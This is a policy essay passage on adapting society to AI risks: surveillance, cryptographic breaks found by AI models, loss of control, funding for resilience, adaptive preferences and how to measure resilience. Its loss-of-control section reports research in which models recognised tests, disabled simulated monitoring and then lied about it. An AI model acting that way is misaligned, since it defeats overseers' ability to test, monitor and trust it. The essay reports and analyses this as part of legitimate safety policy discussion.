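If it were true, one solution would be policing good enough to stop almost every attempt. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software scans for suspicious behaviour, and officials check what it flags. He describes it to show what might be necessary, and he knows a tyrant could use it.

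Such a system would count as adaptation under Bernardi and colleagues' definition because it leaves the dangerous capability available and makes harmful use harder. The hypothesis therefore allows that adaptation could work, but it suggests that the only adequate form might be one few people would want to live under. Toner notes that some members of the AI safety movement have proposed totalitarian surveillance as a long-term solution to technological risk, and she urges those who mean something milder to make that clear.

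The panopticon might not work well either. Suppose it monitors 8 billion people, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack, and that it correctly flags 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. Officials would have to investigate about 801,000 people to find 990 plotters, or about one plotter for every 809 people investigated, and the other ten plotters would go unnoticed.

The better reply to Bostrom is that no technology is yet as easy to use as the glass-and-battery bomb he imagines. As Kapoor and Narayanan argue, a biological attack still takes materials, equipment and skill. Several imperfect obstacles can together be as effective as one nearly perfect obstacle. If four obstacles each independently stop 80% of attackers, 0.16% get past all of them. If each stopped 94%, about 0.0013% would, more than a hundred times fewer. With 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least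 one success would fall from about 80% to about 1%.

This programme is much more attractive than watching everybody, and biologists already want most of it, including screening by every DNA supplier. Its weakness is again that the obstacles may not be independent. A skilled insider may have the training, the equipment and the trust of suppliers, and so pass several obstacles at once. A capable AI model might help an outsider do the same if it can assist with planning, troubleshooting and finding a careless supplier. The reply shows that the world need not be vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, but somebody has to keep the obstacles in place as AI improves.

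### Data copied before a cipher fails

A weakness discovered in an encryption method can expose messages sent before the discovery. A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A spy agency that intercepts the message without the key can store it and wait for somebody to find a weakness in the cipher. Banks and hospitals can then switch to a better cipher for new messages, but they cannot re-encrypt the copies that the agency already has.

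The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether an organisation should worry. Data are at risk if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change ciphers > years until the old cipher fails

For example, a hospital's records might have to stay private for 30 years, switching ciphers might take 5 years, and the old cipher might be secure for only another 15. The hospital is already late, because 30 plus 5 is more than 15. A thief who copies a new record today can read it for the last 15 of its 30 years, and a thief who copies a new record just before the switch can read it for the last 20.

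Experts usually discuss this danger in connection with quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption, but AI may find weaknesses sooner. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures designed to resist forgery by quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each additional bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so going from 128 bits to 64 divides the work by about 18 billion billion. Experts had already reviewed HAWK for two years when the model found the attack in 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000.

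HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Adaptation worked well here because nobody was using the scheme yet. Even a later discovery would have let criminals forge new signatures but not expose old secrets, because a signature shows who sent a message and does not hide what it says. The same article reports that a researcher used Claude to factor RSA-896, a test number for the widely used RSA cipher. This is closer to the kind of harm that exposes old secrets. Keys that short have long been out of favour, but somebody may still have old messages that relied on them.

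On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. The companies had told the American government about cryptographic weaknesses their models had found, which the companies say pose no immediate threat to the public. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Earlier that week, according to Digg's summary of a New York Times report, the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the joint statement did not announce a pause.

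The companies' assurance about the present may well be right, but an attack that threatens nobody this year could still matter to someone whose intercepted records must stay private until 2050. Secrecy gives organisations time to change ciphers before criminals learn of a weakness, which limits how much additional readable data criminals can collect. But it protects the copies they already have only until someone else finds the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser doubts that anyone can count on others not finding it, since discoveries may not stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She favours careful disclosure and opposes slowing the research.

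After a cipher fails, a bank can still cancel an exposed card number, and an employee can change a password. But facts such as a patient's diagnosis or an informant's past cooperation cannot be changed, so the useful adaptations all have to be made before the failure, while the old cipher still seems secure. An organisation can collect less of this data, delete what it no longer needs, or encrypt each message with two unrelated ciphers so that a thief has to break both.

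### Loss of control

Toner excludes the danger that people might lose control of AI systems from her case for adaptation. She writes that societies have long experience of criminals using new tools, but none of machines "smarter and more capable than us". She is much less hopeful that adaptation would help there.

Bernardi and colleagues, on the other hand, use loss of control as one of their three worked examples. In their scenario, nobody intends any harm. AI systems seem to make better decisions than people, so companies, governments and armies delegate more and more decisions to them. The systems' work becomes too complicated for people to check, so the institutions use other AI systems to audit it. Eventually AI alone makes many of the most important decisions, and some of them are terrible.

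As a form of avoidance, the paper suggests keeping AI out of certain high-stakes roles until it has proved trustworthy, much as regulators keep new medicines off the market until they are approved. Its defences include audits, protection for whistleblowers, and laws that require human approval, as a 2023 American bill would for nuclear launches. As a remedy, a government agency could remove a harmful AI decision-maker from its role, much as competition authorities intervene against companies that harm consumers.

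The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly discussing different events. Bengio and colleagues distinguish passive loss of control, in which people rely too heavily on AI, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. Bernardi and colleagues' measures suit the passive kind. For example, a hospital that has let software make too many decisions can take some of them back if it still employs people who know how to make them. But human approval is a weaker safeguard when the person has no time to think. An official who has to approve 500 decisions in an eight-hour day has under a minute for each, and people already tend to defer to automated advice.

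The active kind is more difficult because it interferes with learning from early mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that some AI models can recognise when they are in a test, whereas a medicine behaves the same way in a trial as outside it. In laboratory experiments, models given a goal to achieve at all costs have disabled simulated monitoring and then made false statements about it. A regulator might therefore approve a system based on behaviour that would not continue after testing. Experts disagree about whether the most extreme outcomes, including human extinction, are plausible. But remedies such as removing an AI decision-maker would be of little use in the scenarios behind this concern, which Bengio and colleagues define as those where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

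Bernardi and colleagues also list as a defence a large investment in making AI systems act as people wish, even where people cannot supervise them effectively. Most researchers would call this alignment. Because it changes the AI system itself, it is a technical safeguard by the paper's own definition.

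## Who pays for adaptation, and how can success be told from resignation?

When a developer trains a hosted image generator to refuse requests for fake nudes, it pays for the work and protects everybody whose picture a user might upload. If a generator without that training is already on private computers, other people have to do the work. A woman whose picture was used has to find the fakes and ask each site to delete them, her school has to investigate, and the police have to trace the sender. So even if adaptation prevented as much harm as the safeguard would have, the work would fall to different people, and there might be more of it in total.

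### Targets, small organisations and poorer countries

Much of the burden on the people targeted never appears in a budget. Suppose a fake nude reaches 40 sites and each removal request takes 20 minutes. The woman in it would spend over 13 hours on requests, while the man who made it may have needed one minute. The American 48-hour deadline helps her only after she has found a copy and sent a valid request. Other people keep quiet, like the 41% of women in the UN Women survey who censored themselves on social media to avoid abuse.

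Small organisations pay more for security in proportion to their size because much of the cost is fixed. A specialist's salary of $150,000 would take 5% of the annual income of a clinic that earns $3m, but 0.005% of that of a hospital group that earns $3bn. The volunteers who maintain open-source software earn nothing from it, and they have thousands of AI-discovered flaws still to patch.

Poorer countries face a similar problem on a larger scale. A refusal built into a hosted model can protect someone in Malawi about as well as someone in Canada, at no cost to Malawi's government. Payment delays, cybercrime police and stocks of masks protect only people whose country has them. Even when a defence exists, poorer countries may get it last, as they did with COVID-19 vaccines.

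Bengio and colleagues give two economic reasons to expect too little spending on adaptation. AI developers bear only part of the risks they create, so they have limited reason to pay for society's defences. The benefits of resilience are also spread widely, so each organisation that pays for it keeps only a fraction of the gain.

One answer from the economics of law is to put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply, a principle Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). For a scam payment, that is probably the bank, since it can stop the transfer and the developer of an open voice-cloning model cannot. But someone else can pay for the prevention. For example, a government could tax AI developers to fund security staff for clinics. Without an arrangement like this, the burden tends to fall on whoever has the least power to refuse it, as it did on the pedestrians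 whom the car industry called jaywalkers.

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have used the word "resilience" to promote their philanthropy and to argue against regulation. They mention the objection that companies who talk this way treat the technology as inevitable and leave everyone else to adjust to it. Such companies can still pay for some of the adjustment, and examining the largest AI pledges is one way to check how much they pay.

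### What the large pledges have paid for

In their 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues listed the resilience funding they knew of, and most of the sums were small. Britain's AI Security Institute had awarded up to £4m in seed grants, Anthropic had announced $10m for work on AI's economic effects, and OpenAI had committed $50m to causes such as AI literacy. The exception was a $25bn pledge from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

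That pledge covers curing diseases as well as AI resilience. Zaremba, who heads the foundation's resilience work, says in *Resilience in the age of AI* only that the foundation will spend the money "in the years ahead", and does not say how it will be divided between the two causes.

Most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is on paper. Its $167bn consists of equity in OpenAI and rights to more of it, according to a New York Times report on its 2025 tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation started 2025 with about $14m on hand and gave about $41m in grants that year. Nearly all of this was probably the $40.5m that it gave to 208 American community groups in December, according to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*.

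Spending has grown quickly since. In March, Taylor (2026) promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation would invest at least $1bn over the following year. By early December it had approved $1bn in grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The foundation's larger announcements this year show where some of the money is going. The health data figure comes from Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026), and the community figure from OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

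| Announced in 2026 | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April | $100m | Preventing and treating diseases such as Alzheimer's |
| June (not yet final) | over $130m | AI resilience |
| September | over $125m | Scientific datasets for medical research |
| October | $50m | 163 American nonprofits in community services, arts and journalism |

These come to a little over $400m, so the resilience share of the full $1bn could be larger or smaller than the table suggests. Some of the resilience money will also go to technical safeguards. Zaremba names four areas: biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models, which includes alignment research.

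OpenAI made a separate pledge in September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that it would provide $1bn in subsidised access to its own security tools, training and technical support. The programme starts with American water utilities, power grids, local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks. Project Glasswing did not reach these organisations directly, so the programme is well targeted. But OpenAI is pledging services rather than cash, and it decides what its tools are worth. A discount costs it less than the list price, and some of the recipients may become paying customers. A water company also needs its own staff to install the repairs.

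OpenAI has supported biological defence in a similar way, by offering vetted developers and American government partners access to a specialised model (*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*). This access is useful to laboratories that design vaccines, but it does not supply stockpiles of masks.

These budgets are small beside AI investment. Bengio and colleagues compared resilience funding with the $33.9bn of private investment in generative AI in 2024. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026), Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740bn of capital spending this year. Not all of it is for AI, but at that rate the four companies would spend $130m about every hour and a half.

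The comparison makes society look less prepared than it is, because banks, hospitals and governments spend a great deal on fraud control, computer security and public health without calling it AI resilience. It also does not show how much spending would be enough, since spending on protection need not match spending on the capabilities it protects against. The stronger complaint is that most of the known funding goes to American organisations or to medical research, and little of it visibly goes to people who have already been targeted.

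### Sour grapes

Suppose the money is well spent and, a few years later, people say that AI fakes bother them less. The fakes may be doing less damage, or people may have stopped expecting anything better. Philosophers and economists have studied the second possibility as "adaptive preferences", preferences people have lowered to fit poor circumstances.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox is no longer frustrated, but he is as hungry as before. Elster was interested in cases where a person's preferences change unintentionally. He contrasted them with deliberate "character planning", in which someone recognizes that she cannot have a thing and teaches herself to want something else.

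The economist Amartya Sen saw that such changes could mislead a government. One of his examples is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Among widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Nothing suggested that the widows were healthier. Sen thought the widows had learned to expect so little that they did not see their condition as a reason to complain.

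Martha Nussbaum describes a similar case in *Women and Human Development* (2000). Women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but expressed no anger about it until they learned from a government programme that things could be different. Their discontent then rose, so the programme would have looked like a failure in a satisfaction survey. Nussbaum and Sen therefore judge a life partly by what a person is able to do, such as stay healthy, move about safely and take part in politics.

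A woman who stops posting under her own name, and later says she does not miss it, may, like the fox, have stopped wanting what she cannot have. She would count as a success for adaptation in a survey of distress, but by Nussbaum's standard she has lost an important ability, to speak in public without somebody answering with a fake nude of her.

Serene Khader warns against dismissing what such a woman says. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she argues that people who accept bad conditions usually still have judgement and values of their own, and that many of them are making the best trade-off available to them. In Thorn's survey, 23% of those who had been the subject of a deepfake nude ignored it. Some may not have cared, while others may have wanted the picture gone but expected the school to make things worse.

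Khader argues that outsiders have reason to suspect a preference if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change in better ones. They should then talk to her rather than overrule her. A city could test whether victims' silence reflects contentment by opening a fast, confidential removal service. If reports triple, many of the silent victims had not been content. If everybody knows about the service but hardly anyone uses it, there is more reason to take the victims' indifference seriously.

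### Expectations that were not worth keeping

Lower expectations are not always a loss. People used to expect a photograph to show what had happened, but that was never safe, since Comstock's photographer was already selling faked nudes in 1888. Someone who now asks where a picture came from is prudent rather than resigned, because the comfortable belief she gave up was false and swindlers profited from it.

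Elster's distinction helps tell adaptation from resignation. The woman who stopped trusting images can explain why she changed her mind, and she would probably not want her old trust back even if every image generator vanished tomorrow. The woman who left social media might well return the same day if the threat disappeared. People may guess wrongly about what they would do in that situation, but asking them separates these two cases quite well.

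Many expectations are partly naive and partly worth keeping. An unknown witness with a phone used to be able to film a police beating and have strangers believe her. Some of that belief was naive, but it also gave power to people with no public profile. If the public now ignores her video, that power is lost along with the naivety. Signed records of a video's origin could restore part of it, so it would be a mistake to dismiss the whole expectation as an illusion.

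### When complaints fall by 40%

Officials usually have to judge adaptation from figures such as complaint counts, which depend on both the number of incidents and the share that people report. In a hypothetical city, people file 1,000 complaints about fake intimate images one year and 600 a few years later. The table gives four invented explanations for the drop, with harm measured in days of work or school that victims lose.

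| | Incidents | Share reported | Complaints | Days lost per incident | Total days lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At first | 5,000 | 20% | 1,000 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Fewer fakes | 3,000 | 20% | 600 | 10 | 30,000 |
| Victims give up on complaining | 5,000 | 12% | 600 | 10 | 50,000 |
| Each fake does less damage | 5,000 | 12% | 600 | 3 | 15,000 |
| Fakes spread and victims give up | 10,000 | 6% | 600 | 10 | 100,000 |

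Complaints can fall by the same amount whether harm drops by 70% or doubles. Even the number of incidents and the reporting rate together are not enough to tell success from resignation. The cities in the third and fourth rows of figures match on both measures, yet the first has given up and the second has largely solved its problem.

A rise in complaints can also be good news. Sen pointed out in *Health: perception versus observation* (2002) that Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state but also the most reported illness, while people in Bihar lived much shorter lives and reported far less illness. Keralans were better educated and had more doctors to tell them what was wrong. A city that trains its police and teachers to deal with fakes can likewise expect complaints to rise at first.

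Five measures together would separate most successes from resignation:

- **Incidence.** A survey of a random sample can ask people whether anyone has made a fake of them, whether or not they told the police. It will miss victims who do not know.
- **Reporting rate.** The same survey can ask whether they reported it and, if not, why. "It didn't matter to me" and "nobody would have helped" are very different answers.
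- **Harm per incident.** Lost money, missed work or school, lost jobs and medical treatment depend less on a person's expectations than a question about how upset she was.
- **Recovery time.** This could be the days until a picture is gone, stolen money is back or a hospital's computers work again.
- **Withdrawal from public life.** Researchers can track how many people stop posting, turn down interviews or decide not to stand for office, and ask what they would do if the threat were gone.

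Withdrawal matters because it can make the other figures look better. Suppose 10,000 women in a country write about politics online, and people make fakes of 5% of them each year, which is 500 women. If 4,000 of the 10,000 stop writing, the yearly number of women targeted falls to 300. That is also a 40% fall, although each woman who still writes is in as much danger as before.

This has happened with traffic. Mayer Hillman, John Adams and John Whitelegg found in *One False Move* (1990) that the share of English seven- and eight-year-olds who went to school without an adult had fallen from 80% in 1971 to 9% in 1990. Child road deaths had also fallen sharply, which the government took as evidence that roads had become safer. The researchers thought instead that parents had judged the roads so dangerous that they kept their children away from them.

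Good measurement costs money because it requires large surveys. If 1% of people are targets in a year, each survey needs nearly 8,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 40% fall in that share. Thorn's surveys of about 1,000 young people are too small to detect such a fall when the harm is that rare.

### Measuring capacity in advance

Some dangers are too rare or too destructive to judge by counting victims, so researchers have tried to measure how prepared a society is beforehand. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose doing so with indicators in three groups:

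- Vulnerability covers background conditions that make a society easier to hurt, such as poverty, poor health or heavy dependence on digital services.
- Coping capacity covers the means to respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services, medical stockpiles and the speed at which people install patches.
- Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training security staff or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

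An assessor decides what each group means for a particular risk and then picks measurable proxies for it. For example, the number of GitHub users in a country might indicate how many people there could work in computer security. The data can come from officials, outside experts or published statistics.

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological attacks. They identified several weak points, including medical stockpiles and the government's own cybersecurity, but did not calculate an overall score. They had no agreed level of preparedness to compare Australia with, so they could not tell whether it was resilient enough. The prototype does not cover fraud, fake images or over-reliance on AI. They considered including loss of control but thought nobody had defined it well enough to assess a society's capacity to deal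 with it.

An index of capacity can also mislead. The 2019 Global Health Security Index ranked the United States and Britain first and second, yet both then had very high death rates from COVID-19. Ledesma and colleagues, some of whom had helped to produce the index, argued in 2023 that it matched outcomes better once they allowed for the ages of countries' populations and for deaths that weaker health systems had failed to count. That is a fair defence, and it shows again that good record-keeping can make a country look worse. But a country can have laboratories and still use them badly, and an index of capacity will not show this before an emergency.

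In 2026, Simons and colleagues reversed the framework to examine how companies that deploy AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with tools) affect everyone else's resilience. They wrote 16 indicators, such as whether a company can halt an agent quickly and whether it publishes its incidents. They searched 21 of Microsoft's public documents for 306 keywords and kept 142 relevant passages.

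Microsoft did best where resilience also helped it sell products, such as controls on agents' identities and tools for cyberdefence. Its documents were weaker on limits set in advance, duties to shut an agent down, public reporting of incidents, and remedies for people harmed. They also tended to make customers responsible for safe use. Risk thresholds were covered in 25 passages, more than any other indicator, but firm limits were still among the gaps, so counting mentions alone would have overstated the company's performance.

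This method measures what a company discloses, which may understate or overstate what it does. Several of the indicators, such as testing a model's capabilities before release, are also technical safeguards, so a high score would not mean that society had adapted. Simons and colleagues suggest checking whether companies that score well have fewer or milder incidents. Until somebody does, we can't tell from either version of the framework whether a better score means less harm.

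### What has been tested

Bengio and colleagues found that many resilience measures for AI were at an early stage or had not been systematically evaluated. Later trials do not provide that evaluation, because they mostly test whether a lesson improves a skill. The trial of the half-hour training for intelligence analysts, for instance, did not measure whether they made fewer serious mistakes once back at work. Some money is now going into measurement. OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* commits $2m to an international research network that will develop ways to measure AI's effects on children.

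Many measures would be easy to test properly. A bank that plans to delay large transfers to new payees could start with a random half of its customers, then compare fraud losses between the two halves and count how often the delay held up a legitimate payment. An education authority could introduce a programme on fake nudes in some schools a year before the others and survey pupils in all the schools about incidents and reporting as well as attitudes.

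No one can run such a trial on an engineered pandemic or a national power cut, and Casper and Mindermann add that it is difficult to prepare for incidents nobody has foreseen. But organisations can rehearse parts of the response. For example, a hospital can switch off its main records system for a morning and restore it from backups to learn, before an attack, whether the backups work and how long recovery takes.
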